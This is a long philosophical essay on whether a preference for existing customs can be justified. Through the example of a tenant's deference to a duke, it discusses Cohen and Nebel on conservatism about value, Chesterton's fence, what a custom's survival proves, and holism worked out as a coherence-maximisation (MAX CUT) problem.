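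She has another good objection to inferring moral truth from a trend. Europeans spent several centuries before about 1950 acquiring colonies. If Huemer had lived in 1750, he might have concluded that history was moving towards colonialism and that colonialism was therefore correct.

Huemer and Hanson can both accept that if the tenants dropped their deference when they no longer needed the steward's goodwill, it had probably been protecting the existing order. They disagree about whether the tenants were correct to drop it, and the tenants' getting richer doesn't settle this. Wealth might have removed a temptation that had been distorting their judgement, or it might equally have made them too comfortable to see what they owed to others. In many places people have also given up strict duties to their ancestors and to travelling strangers. We can't tell from the dates alone whether they had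 discovered that these duties were mistaken or had just stopped needing them.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about self-interest. Nathan Cofnas has argued that it explains the move to liberal values better than moral insight does, and that self-interest does not track the truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, claims to find a gap in this explanation. At least one of its assumptions, that self-interest does not track the truth, is easy to question. Some philosophers think that morality consists of rules that self-interested people would rationally agree on. If they are right, then a process in which people pursue their interests and end up agreeing on liberal rules could track moral truth quite well.

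### Are we just congratulating ourselves?

Anybody who says that societies have improved is judging the past by present standards. By the standards of a medieval bishop, societies have been getting worse for centuries. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer defends judgements of progress against this complaint. He argues that social change is biased in favour of moral improvement, though unlike Huemer he doesn't think there are moral facts independent of our minds.

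He observes that we also judge old science and mathematics by present standards, and this doesn't usually bother us. He then compares two stories about a society of chess players. In the first, they all wake up one morning playing poker, and it would be arbitrary for them to look down on chess. In the second, chess suits some of them and not others. The dissatisfied players demand a few rules from poker, more people are happy with the result, and they gradually adopt the rest. Neighbouring societies notice and copy them. These people have learned from experience, so their preference for poker is not arbitrary.

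In Sauer's account, this works because people can copy other societies or move to them. In the Middle Ages more than 80 towns copied the laws of Magdeburg, in Germany. Under those laws a man no longer had to answer for a murder his son had committed, which was fairer and probably deterred murderers better. Sauer thinks people tend to join or imitate societies that treat them well, so the rules that spread tend to be better ones.

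This helps with the circularity, because the people who moved to Magdeburg didn't need our values to see that they preferred it. If tenants who had lived both on the duke's estate and in a free town nearly always chose the town, that would be some evidence in its favour, provided they had a real choice. But a village might also have moved from disorder to rule by a duke one step at a time, in response to real complaints about bandits, and neighbouring villages might have copied it, much as with Sauer's chess players. To say that the villagers were learning when they left the duke but not when they first submitted to him, we would have to compare what they were escaping in each case and who was using force.

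In *Future-Proof Ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, looks for moral views that would not embarrass us if we looked back on them from a wiser future. He notes that people who relied on intuition and convention in the past endorsed terrible things, and he suggests relying more on three ideas: applying a few principles consistently, seeking the greatest good for the greatest number, and counting the interests of anything that can feel pleasure or pain, including animals and perhaps some AI systems.

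The proposal would quickly rule out deference to dukes. It would also make partiality to family much harder to defend, and if applied strictly, it would allow people to break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good. But Karnofsky follows some non-utilitarian personal rules, such as keeping his word, and uses utilitarianism mainly for questions like where to donate.

He also has to assume that people in the future will be wiser than we are, not just different. Perhaps they will be, if they know more and think carefully. But a villager who tried to future-proof his ethics while the dukes were still gaining power might have concluded from the trend that he should defer to them more.

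## Could preserving what exists be worth valuing?

The tests for status quo bias put the burden of proof on whoever prefers things as they are. Conservatives meet that burden in two very different ways. Some argue that valuable things deserve protection because they already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Others argue that a custom that has lasted for centuries probably does some good that nobody has noticed, so we can't easily tell what would be better.

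The argument from hidden benefits and the argument that existing valuable things deserve protection both favor leaving the village alone, but they are different arguments. Suppose a perfectly reliable adviser tells the villagers that a new arrangement would be slightly better than their present one, all effects included. The argument from hidden benefits then fails, because the adviser has already counted them. Someone who thinks existing valuable things deserve protection can still object. Or suppose the villagers founded an excellent school last week. They can't appeal to its long survival, but they may already have a reason to keep it rather than close it and open a marginally better one.

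### Cohen and his college

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist who had debated functional explanation with Elster, opposed the Conservative Party. But in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), a paper published after his death, he defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

Otsuka (2012) explains in his *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings that the paper grew out of a dispute at All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford. Somebody had proposed that the college accept outside funding, and Cohen wanted to preserve it as it was. He later agreed to write about a fictional college instead, in case readers mocked him for defending his own elite institution. Otsuka put All Souls back in, partly to preserve something of value.

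Suppose the money would have made All Souls a slightly better place for research but a less independent and less peculiar one. If we care only about the amount of academic value in the world, the college should take the money. Cohen thought that people who care about All Souls care about the college itself, not only about how much value they could get out of its buildings and endowment.

He called this valuing something as the particular valuable thing that it is. In his view, somebody who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere vessel for beauty. Classical utilitarians would see nothing wrong with replacing the statue, at least if nobody minded losing it.

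Cohen also defended personal valuing, in which someone values a thing because of their relation to it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a woman who keeps her wedding dress. A more beautiful dress couldn't replace it, because it isn't the one she wore. They also imagine a family with an arthritic old dog, Jessie, who are offered a livelier puppy by a friend. The family could put Jessie down to make room for the puppy, but this would be a poor way to treat a member of the family.

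Cohen's remaining idea is that we should accept some things as given instead of shaping them to suit ourselves. He describes a man who replaces any defective parts of his body that are still flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen finds this ghastly, but Pugh and colleagues aren't sure it is. In our village, accepting the given is the most dangerous of Cohen's ideas, because a parson who wants tenants to know their place will tell them to accept it as given.

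Cohen didn't think we should always keep what we have. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the view in a formula. We should replace an existing thing x with y only when y − x > Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the particular value x has in addition to its intrinsic value. If a statue has an intrinsic value of 100 and a particular value of 20, we should keep it when the alternative is worth 115 but replace it when the alternative is worth 125. Cohen admitted that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

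Cohen didn't say how large the additional value is. He compared philosophers like himself to people who care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. Harry (2007) replied in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that how much one value counts against another is a philosophical question too. For our purposes it is probably the more important question, because Cohen's principle will almost never change what the villagers should do if the additional value is tiny, and will rule out nearly all reform if it is huge.

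### Nebel's defence of preferring the status quo

If Cohen is right, some of what psychologists count as bias may be reasonable, as Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. He uses "status quo bias" in a broader sense that leaves open whether the preference for the status quo is justified.

His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We have reason to preserve existing valuable things, including practices and traditions, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value.
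2. If so, we have reason to prefer outcomes in which those things survive.
3. This reason depends on the things' already existing. If something else had existed in their place, we would have had a reason to preserve that instead.
4. So a preference that favours whatever is the status quo can be a response to a good reason.

Nebel doesn't claim that we have reason to prefer something just because it is the status quo. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, even giving drivers vivid memories of having always done so. Many people would say that the mere fact that people now drive on the left gives Parliament no reason to prefer it. Cohen's principle wouldn't supply a reason either, unless something about driving on the left is valuable for its own sake.

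The argument gives people who oppose both more and less of something a way to answer the reversal test. Someone who rejects both higher and lower human intelligence could say that either change would damage our existing ways of life, which are valuable though imperfect. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, since the reasons for raising intelligence might still be stronger.

Nebel also thinks that many economists aren't entitled to call status quo bias irrational. They tend to believe that all our reasons come from our own preferences, so they need to find a fault in this preference that doesn't depend on what is preferred. Lack of information isn't that fault, because people favour the status quo even in experiments where they know as much about the alternatives. Arbitrariness is a more plausible candidate, but Nebel argues that these economists can't appeal to it either. Derek Parfit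 described a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Nearly everyone finds his attitude arbitrary, and Nebel argues that it is arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays makes agony matter less. Someone who thinks all reasons come from preferences can't appeal to that fact.

This gives the tenant a new defence of his partiality to his family. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret what happened, however good the new children are. A mother who refuses to swap her son for a better-behaved boy would fail a test that looked only at the boys' qualities, but we would think less of her if she agreed to the swap.

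The same defence could apply to deference to rank if the practice is valuable in itself. A royalist might say that the village has an old and graceful way of life, with its own manners and ceremonies, that nobody should scrap for a slight improvement. Though the defence comes from a Marxist, it concedes a lot to the royalist, who no longer has to show that life under dukes is better than every alternative, only that it is valuable and that the alternatives aren't much better.

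### Is it existence that matters?

One objection to Cohen and Nebel's conservatism about value, made in the blog post *Against Conservatism About Value*, is that it turns status quo bias directly into a theory. If people would feel attached to whatever existed, even if it deserved no special treatment, their feeling that existing things deserve such treatment is weak evidence that they do.

The objection has some force, because people in the experiments also favoured investments and galaxies, which seem like poor candidates for cherishing. The psychological tendency is much broader than Cohen's principle would justify. Nebel himself doubts that the principle covers Coca-Cola, whose customers rebelled in 1985 when the company replaced the original formula with one that did better in blind taste tests. He also warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it as a rationalisation.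 But it remains implausible that Job should have been satisfied with ten new children, and anyone who explains away that judgement will probably have to explain away much of what people think about love.

A more moderate objection is that the examples show that we value a thing's history, which isn't what Cohen thought they showed. Pugh and colleagues ask us to imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* to make an even better sculpture of Eve. Most people would want to keep the *David*. In a second case, he has enough stone left to make the *Eve* as well, but as soon as he finishes it he announces a still better idea that requires destroying the *Eve*. This seems much less objectionable, even though the *Eve* exists just as much as the *David* does. The difference is that the *Eve* has no history, whereas people have admired the *David* for centuries and it has a place in the story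 of human art.

If the things in Cohen's cases seem worth preserving mainly because of their history, the cases may not require a new principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count historical significance as one kind of value. The royalist might welcome this, since deference to rank has a long history. But history can also lower a thing's value. If the duke's family enforced the bowing with evictions, it is hard to see why the custom's three-hundred-year history should count in its favour.

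Another explanation, from Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), is that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and find it painful to lose them. That pain gives us a reason to be gentle with an old man who has taken his hat off to dukes for sixty years and is upset when his neighbours stop. But it is a much weaker reason to teach the practice to his grandchildren, who aren't attached to it yet.

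### Protecting whatever came last

Bader shows that if existence itself adds value, we can end up protecting our mistakes. The earlier statue is worth 100 and has a particular value of 20. We could replace it with statue y, worth 115, or statue z, worth 125. We ought to choose z, because only z is better than the original by more than 20. But suppose a careless sculptor makes y instead. Now that y exists, it has its own particular value, say 20 again. Since z is only 10 better than y, we ought to keep y, although we ought never to have made it.

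The same could happen after a revolution. Suppose the villagers replace the duke with an elected committee when they should have chosen a court. Conservatism about value, which supported keeping the duke a few months earlier, from then on supports keeping the committee. Bader adds that our attitudes will be inconsistent over time, because we should regret the prospect of the change beforehand but may have to be glad about it, or at least indifferent, afterwards.

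Nebel would accept some of this. He argues that it can be rational to prefer x to y while x exists and y to x while y exists, since nobody has to hold both preferences at once. But he came to think that Cohen's version of the principle has other faults (Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). It seems to give us reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation that a better one could replace. And if All Souls had just taken the outside money, admitted undergraduates, begun hosting kindergarten birthday parties and become a Christian rock label, a conservative ought to want the old college back, but Cohen's principle would give reason to keep the new one, assuming it still has some value.

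In the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's version, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we *value*. This helps with All Souls, because nobody has had time to become attached to the record label. But Nebel objects that we also have reason to preserve things we don't care about, such as other people's religions or a distant wilderness nobody has seen. He proposes that we should preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake when survival is good for them. People are the clearest case, and he is inclined to include works of art and friendships. He excludes the Nazi Party because, although survival would be good for it, it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

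### The limit on what deserves conserving

Cohen wanted to conserve what is valuable, so he saw no reason to conserve injustice, which is the opposite of valuable. Nebel agrees that the principle gives us no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and urges particular caution when the status quo perpetuates them.

Because of this limit, the tenant can't use Cohen's principle to find out whether he should keep deferring to the duke. The principle gives him a reason to continue if deference is a valuable practice, but not if it is an injustice. To tell which it is, he needs to know whether dukes deserve deference, or at least whether demanding it wrongs anyone.

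Nebel faces a similar difficulty with people who have adapted to bad circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen described a "dominated housewife" who learns to want no more than she has. If it is sometimes rational to prefer the status quo, perhaps her preference is rational too. Nebel answers that domination gives her good reasons not to want the status quo, so preferring it would be irrational. This seems right, but he can say it only because he already believes domination is bad. As Geuss found, critics of ideology struggle to say exactly which kinds of power count as domination and why.

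Valuable and unjust things often come together. Nebel mentions Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. He suggests that in most such cases the injustice matters more, though we may still have reason to regret what we lose by ending it. All Souls may be another example. A commenter on Harry's post noted that the college's prized independence depends on its investments, so it lives on rents. The duke's library and harvest supper depend on rents too.

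Cohen's principle is more useful once the sorting is done. If the villagers have decided that deference is unjust but the harvest supper is a good thing, they have a reason to keep the supper when the deference goes, even if a slightly better party could replace it. Bader asks whether existing *bad* things should receive the opposite treatment, so that their existence gives us extra reason to get rid of them. He points out that this could make things steadily worse through changes that each look like an improvement. Suppose an arrangement is worth −10, and we subtract another 5 because it exists. We would then replace it with one worth −12, which would count as −17 once it existed, so we would replace that with one worth −14, and so on. Cohen avoids this problem because he gives no rule for existing bad things, but he also doesn't explain why good and bad things should be treated differently.

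### Wisdom that nobody can explain

Someone who can't tell whether a custom is valuable might treat its age as a clue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars think conservatism became a self-conscious standpoint with Edmund Burke's critique of the French Revolution. Burke, an Irish-born politician, published his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in 1790. He thought that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the ages. He preferred to look for the wisdom hidden in an old prejudice before trying to get rid of it. He also noticed that political schemes often begin well and end badly, because the people who plan them can't foresee remote effects. Burke accepted that states need some means of change to survive, but he was defending hereditary monarchy and nobility, so our royalist can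 quote him directly.

Friedrich Hayek, the twentieth-century economist, suggested how a society might accumulate such wisdom without any individual having it. Groups come to follow different rules, often by accident. Groups whose rules work well grow and attract outsiders, while others shrink or copy them. After many generations, people follow rules about property and contracts whose benefits nobody planned and few could explain. This would be the kind of mechanism Elster asked for.

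In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who comes across a fence in a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, because only someone who knows what the fence is for can judge whether to remove it. People now call this principle Chesterton's fence.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a modern example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root, contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. This work takes up a large part of a woman's working day.

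An intelligent cook might decide that most of the traditional method of preparing cassava is a waste of time. If she just boils the roots, they stop tasting bitter and nobody falls ill that evening. But some of the cyanide remains, and over several years it can damage the thyroid and the nervous system. By then, nobody would have much reason to blame the new recipe. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the method of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem in parts of Africa hundreds of years later.

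The Tukanoan case shows that a tradition can contain knowledge its followers don't have. The cooks couldn't have explained the chemistry, but one who dropped every step that nobody could justify would have poisoned her family. It would be wrong to call their persistence status quo bias. A value can likewise do more than protect the existing order even if nobody can explain what justifies it.

It is much less clear that deference resembles cassava processing. Once somebody measured the cyanide, everyone could agree on what the tradition was for, because everyone wants to avoid paralysis. Even if a historian measured all the effects of deference, the royalist and the radical would still disagree about whether they were good. The tenant may also be able to satisfy Chesterton. A historian can learn from the eviction records who put up this fence and why, but not whether it has since acquired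 another use.

### How much does survival prove?

The fact that a norm has survived is evidence of hidden benefit only if beneficial norms survive more often than others. The difference could be small. Suppose that over some period a beneficial norm has a 0.6 chance of surviving and a norm that merely protects itself has a 0.5 chance. If we begin by thinking that a norm is equally likely to be either kind, then after learning that it survived, our confidence that it is beneficial should be

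0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

So it rises from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, but it's easy to believe that the real chances are close together, because a norm that makes people punish its critics can easily survive without doing anyone any good.

A conservative will say that old customs have survived many such periods. If each period is a century and the chances stay the same, five centuries of survival should raise our confidence to about 71 per cent, and ten to about 86 per cent, which would be respectable evidence.

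But self-protecting norms presumably differ in how well they protect themselves. Suppose half of them have a 0.9 chance of surviving each century and the other half have a 0.1 chance. Their average chance of surviving the first century is still 0.5, so our confidence that a surviving norm is beneficial is still 55 per cent at that point. After five centuries, nearly all of the weaker half have gone, but about 59 per cent of the stronger half remain, which is about 30 per cent of all self-protecting norms. Only about 8 per cent of the beneficial norms have lasted that long. Our confidence that a surviving norm is beneficial should now be about 21 per cent, so its great age has become a reason for suspicion.

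Beneficial norms also vary in durability, and if some are extremely durable, the result could be reversed. The calculation shows that we can't learn much from a custom's age until we know what else could have kept it going, not that old customs are usually bad.

### When survival is better evidence

Competition between groups can make it harder for useless norms to last, as Hayek thought. If competition reduced a self-protecting norm's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.2 and left a beneficial norm's chance at 0.6, learning that a norm had survived one period would raise our confidence that it was beneficial from 50 to 75 per cent. But groups can also win by being good at conquest. If a village trains every boy to fight and then takes over its peaceful neighbours, its customs can survive without benefiting the boys or the neighbours.

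Freedom to leave helps with this, as it did in Sauer's account of progress, because people can move away from norms that are bad for *them*. The survival of the duke's village counts for very little if he sends men to bring back tenants who leave, or if tenants would lose their land by leaving. Hayek preferred voluntary moral rules for a related reason. When people can break a rule and bear the disapproval, a few will try something different, and others can see how it turns out.

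A norm's survival is also better evidence of its worth when the people who set it bear its burdens. A Tukanoan woman who decides how long to leave the cassava will be eating it with her children. Similarly, people who insist on promise-keeping have to keep their own promises even when it is inconvenient, so the norm's survival is fairly good evidence that it is worth the trouble. Dukes, however, receive the deference they insist on, so they could maintain the custom for centuries without experiencing its burdens, and they might be the last to notice if it harmed the village.

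Suppressing dissent keeps bad norms alive, so a norm's survival becomes weaker evidence that it is beneficial. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that a norm is beneficial. If punishing critics raises a self-protecting norm's chance of survival to 80 per cent, while a beneficial norm's chance stays at 60 per cent, learning that the norm survived should lower our confidence to about 43 per cent. Silencing critics also hides slow harms like those that made cassava dangerous. For example, a tenant who noticed that villages without dukes had fewer hungry winters would have kept quiet for fear of punishment.

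Even good evidence concerns the conditions in which the custom lasted. Janhonen's short essay *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* applies the argument to status quo bias itself, and suggests that such an ingrained disposition probably has some enduring adaptive value. The bias may well have kept people from eating unfamiliar berries. But it evolved among people who lived in small bands without hereditary dukes, so its usefulness to them is very weak evidence about whether the tenant should trust it when it makes him want to keep his duke.

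## Why might judging one value require judging them all?

Each attempt to judge deference so far has relied on some other value. Many philosophers would say the tenant should have expected this, because they accept holism about justification, the view that a belief or value is justified by how it fits with the rest rather than on its own.

The tenant may need only some of his other values to judge deference, or he may need all of them. He can start now if he needs only a few, but if he needs them all, he has to settle every other moral question before he can decide whether to take off his hat. People often cite the best-known arguments for holism as proof that he needs all of them, but most of these arguments show only that he needs some.

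### Rebuilding the boat at sea

In 1932, the Austrian philosopher and social scientist Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They cannot take it apart in a dry dock and start again with the best materials. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Neurath was writing about science, but philosophers have since also applied the image to morality.

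In Neurath's image of a ship repaired at sea, a sailor who repairs the bow needs somewhere to stand, but he doesn't need to inspect the stern first. Over many years he might replace every plank. By the same analogy, the tenant can judge deference before he has judged everything else, though he will be relying on something he hasn't yet checked.

The novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis began *The Abolition of Man* with a school textbook that taught pupils that statements of value only report the speaker's feelings. Lewis pointed out that its authors, whom he called Gaius and Titius, must have written it to produce some result they thought good. He concluded that they were sceptical about other people's values but not about their own.

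He then imagined an "Innovator" who wants to replace sentiment with a solid basis for morality. The test case is dying for one's country. The Innovator might say that such deaths are useful to the community, but they are useful only to the survivors, and a soldier can ask why he should be the one to die. The Innovator might appeal to reason, but "this will preserve society" doesn't imply "do this" unless society ought to be preserved, which is already a value. Finally, the Innovator might appeal to an instinct to preserve the species. But people have many instincts that conflict, and we can't decide which to follow by appealing to one of the instincts in conflict.

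Lewis thought that the Innovator really gets his concern for future generations from traditional morality, which Lewis called the Tao. He believed that Confucius, the Stoics, Jesus and many others had taught roughly the same principles. These included duties to children as well as duties to parents and ancestors, and Lewis asked what right the Innovator has to keep the first and reject the rest. His epigraph, from Confucius, was "He who sets to work on a different strand destroys the whole fabric".

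This challenge applies to the village radical, who attacks deference in the name of fairness but learned both from the same parson. Lewis is right that the radical needs fairness, or something like it, to make his case. But Lewis also held that if the values the Innovator keeps are valid, those he rejects are equally valid, and this doesn't follow. Two values can come from one tradition and differ greatly in merit, just as a cook can trust her grandmother's bread recipe and throw out her cough remedy. Principles in a tradition also bear on each other, so if fairness counts against deference, the radical has a reason to treat them differently.

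Lewis allowed for some reform. He thought that people who understand the spirit of traditional morality can change it in ways that spirit demands. He considered it a real advance to go from Confucius's rule against doing to others what we would not want done to us to the Christian rule of doing to others what we would want done to us. The radical can say that he is making the same kind of change, because the parson taught him that everyone is a child of God and he has applied this to hats. Lewis would want to know whether the radical really understands the tradition. He thought such understanding requires the right upbringing, but the duke believes that he had the right upbringing himself.

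### Can a value judge itself?

In his last lecture, Lewis imagined people in the far future who can decide what all later generations will value. He thought they couldn't rely on their sense of duty to make that decision, because they would also be deciding whether anyone should go on having one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees in *On the abolition of man*, an essay in a series about AI and the control of future values. He argues that a person can be both the judge and the thing judged. Suppose we could make ourselves stop loving joy and start loving rocks and suffering. We could sensibly refuse because the change would lead us to create a world of rocks and suffering. Lewis would say that we refuse only because we already love joy. Carlsmith agrees, but sees nothing confused about that. Strictly, he adds, we are using our present love of joy to choose between two things we might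 love in future.

This is a good answer to the charge of confusion, but a royalist can use it too. He would refuse a pill that ended his reverence for dukes, because he would then stop honouring people he thinks deserve honour. Almost any strongly held value makes a person want to keep it. The tenant learns more by asking what his *other* values imply about deference. He might ask whether he would want his daughter to bow, or whether he would think deference fair if he held the title. Those answers could still be wrong, but they don't just repeat the view he is examining.

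He might hope to avoid relying on any values by reflecting for a long time and accepting whatever he then believed. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith said he doesn't think there is an "off-the-shelf, pre-normative notion of reflection", meaning one that we could describe without already judging how people ought to think. We can put a person through many processes and see what he says after each, but we still have to decide what to make of the answers.

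Suppose the tenant could spend a year in the duke's chapel, a year in a free town, or a year reading the eviction records. He might come back from each with a different opinion. He needs a view about good thinking to tell which year led him to reflect and which merely influenced him. Constructivists face the same problem because they have to explain what makes some kinds of reflection the right kind.

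Some requirements are much less controversial than others, though. Carlsmith's easiest example is that we shouldn't act on a false picture of the facts, which a royalist and a radical can both accept. This requirement discredits reverence based on a myth about noble blood, but not the reverence of a tenant who simply thinks that rank deserves respect.

### Doubting everything and doubting some things

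It wouldn't help the tenant to distrust everything the village taught him. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), the philosopher Katia Vavova explained why doubt that broad doesn't work. She was responding to arguments from natural selection like Street's, and she asked what we may assume while we check whether selection misled us.

If we set aside every belief about what is good or right, we have no reason to think that natural selection misled us, because we have nothing to check our values against. For all we know, morality requires exactly what selection favoured, or it requires us to scream at purple things. But if we keep some evaluative beliefs, for instance that pain is bad and that children matter, we can check others against them. We may then find that selection misled us about strangers but led us to the right view about pain.

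Street would object that the beliefs we kept are suspect too. Vavova replies that we are in the same position with our senses, since nobody can check their eyesight without looking at something. In her view, we should revise our beliefs only if we have a reason to think we are mistaken, and lacking independent proof that we are reliable is not such a reason.

If the tenant sets aside everything he learned in the village, he also sets aside the idea that nobody earns respect by making threats. He can then learn from the history of the evictions only that some families moved house. To find that history disturbing, he has to keep some of the morality he grew up with.

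In *Debunking Debunking* (2016), Regina Rini described a related problem for people who want to debunk only *some* moral judgements. They have to claim that a certain psychological process doesn't track moral truth, and this claim depends on a moral judgement. Greene, for example, needed the judgement that pushing a man makes no moral difference by itself. But that judgement also came from some psychological process, so the debunker should check whether that process tracks moral truth, which requires a further moral judgement, and so on.

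In the village, the tenant distrusts his reverence for the duke because it came from fear, and he thinks fear is a poor guide to what people deserve. He learned this from a schoolmaster whom the duke had dismissed, and who may have taught it out of resentment. If resentment is a poor guide too, the tenant can discount the lesson, but he learned that from the parson, whose motives he could also question. He has to stop questioning somewhere, and the royalist will ask why he didn't stop before he began to doubt the duke.

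Because of Rini's regress, we can't test one judgement without relying on an untested one. This is less of a problem for someone who already accepts, as in Neurath's boat, that we have to rely on some judgements while we test others. He can stop when he reaches a judgement that he has no particular reason to doubt, and return to it if a reason turns up. This works best when his opponent also accepts the judgement. A royalist, for example, may well agree that threats don't earn respect. If he doesn't, the two of them have to keep looking for common ground, and they may never find any.

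### Values as a network

Neurath, Vavova and Rini give the tenant good reason to think that he needs some other values to judge deference, but values about quite different matters may have no bearing on it. Whether they do depends on how values are connected.

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, offered an exact account of what it is for beliefs, goals or values to fit together. It works like this:

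1. Take a finite set of elements, which here are values.
2. Some pairs of elements support each other and some pairs conflict. Each of these links has a weight, which is a number for its strength.
3. Divide the elements into those you accept and those you reject.
4. A support link counts if you accept both elements or reject both. A conflict counts if you accept exactly one of the two.
5. Add up the weights of the links that count. The most coherent division is the one with the highest total.

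Some elements can be more general than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Rawls thought that people have considered judgements at every level, from particular cases to abstract principles. The elements could include both "this tenant owes the duke no bow" and "people have the same standing whatever their birth".

The definition has an odd consequence. If someone swaps everything he accepts for everything he rejects, exactly the same links count and the total stays the same. Fit alone therefore can't tell us whether to accept equality and reject deference or do the reverse. We also need to know how credible each value is before we consider its links. We can call this the value's own support, and add it to the total when the tenant accepts the value. (Mathematically, it is a support link to an extra element that he always accepts.)

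Suppose the tenant is considering four values, with these invented weights:

- *Own support:* equality 5, loyalty 2, deference 1, family partiality 1.
- *Support links:* deference and loyalty 2, loyalty and family partiality 3.
- *Conflict:* deference and equality 4.

If he keeps all four values, he gets 9 points from their own support and 5 from the two support links, but none from the conflict, for a total of 14. If he drops only deference, he loses its own support of 1 and the 2 points from its link to loyalty, but he gains 4 because he now accepts only one of the two conflicting values. His total rises to 15, the highest possible.

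Suppose he reads a pamphlet about inheritance and realises that family partiality also conflicts with equality, with a weight of 2. If he still drops only deference, his total stays at 15. But if he keeps equality and drops the other three, his total is 16. Suppose instead that he never reads the pamphlet but starts out less sure of equality, giving it an own support of 2. He should then drop equality and keep deference, for a total of 13.

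| Values he accepts | Original weights | Partiality–equality conflict of 2 added | Original weights, but equality's support is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Equality, loyalty, partiality | **15** | 15 | 12 |
| Deference, loyalty, partiality | 13 | 15 | **13** |
| Equality only | 14 | **16** | 11 |

There are twelve other combinations, and all of them score lower than any of these four in every column.

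Loyalty is the most surprising case. It conflicts with no other value, and the pamphlet doesn't mention it, yet the tenant should keep it before he reads the pamphlet and drop it afterwards. Once partiality conflicts with equality, he gains by dropping partiality only if he drops loyalty too, because those two support each other and loyalty had already lost its connection with deference. So a discovery about one pair of values can change whether he should keep a third. This is a much better reason than Neurath's boat for thinking that he may have to examine all his values.

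The result partly depends on the rule that a support link counts even when he rejects both values. The rule makes sense if he holds both values for the same reason. If he believes in loyalty and in partiality only because he thinks people owe more to their own, giving up that thought removes the case for both. The rule makes less sense if loyalty merely helps people look after their families. If support links counted only when he accepted both values, keeping equality alone would score 11 after he read the pamphlet. Dropping deference and dropping equality would tie at 15, and he would keep loyalty either way.

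### How hard is it to find the best combination?

Four values have 16 possible combinations, which anyone can check in an evening. Each added value doubles the number. With 100 values there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion every second would need roughly 40 trillion years. Thagard and Verbeurgt think a person has thousands or even millions of beliefs.

They showed that probably no method, even one that avoids checking every combination, is both exact and quick in every case. Their proof uses a problem called MAX CUT, which starts with a network of points joined by weighted lines. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. A coherence problem that contains only conflicts is the same problem, because a conflict adds its weight to the total exactly when its two elements are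 in different groups. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) gives the general version, in which the most coherent division is a maximum cut of the weighted network.

MAX CUT is NP-complete. This means, roughly, that we can quickly check whether a proposed division reaches a given total, but that a quick method for finding such divisions would also let us quickly solve thousands of other problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly. A method is "quick" if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of elements. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method for these problems exists. If they are right, there is no quick general procedure for finding the most coherent set of values.

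People could do fairly well with a rougher method, such as considering the values one at a time and accepting each one if that adds more to the total than rejecting it. Thagard and Verbeurgt found that the result can depend heavily on the order. Under the original weights, a tenant who begins with deference accepts it, because nothing yet counts against it. He then accepts loyalty and partiality. When he reaches equality, accepting it adds 5 and rejecting it adds 4, so he accepts it too and ends up with all four values and 14 points. If he had left deference until last, he would have rejected it and reached 15. A village that teaches children deference before equality may therefore produce adults who believe in both.

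He can improve on this by changing whichever single decision raises the total most, then repeating until no change helps. If he starts with all four values, he drops deference and reaches 15. But this method can also leave him stuck. Suppose that after a revolution he has given up everything except equality, which scores 14. Taking back loyalty alone lowers the total to 11, and taking back partiality alone lowers it to 12. He would have to take back both together to reach 15, so he will never get there by reconsidering one value at a time.

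Other methods work on all the elements at once. In one, each element is a unit in an artificial neural network, and units raise or lower each other's activity until the network settles. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that networks for judging scientific and legal arguments, some with more than 150 propositions, settled in fewer than 200 rounds. They also use this method to answer the objection that holism is circular. If deference depends on loyalty and loyalty depends on deference, the network adjusts both together, so neither has to come first. This explains how values can support each other without a vicious circle, though it doesn't show that the values the network selects are true.

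In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a quick procedure for MAX CUT that is guaranteed to achieve, on average, at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible total. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that it also works for coherence problems. So the difficulty of finding the best combination is not a reason to give up looking for a good one.

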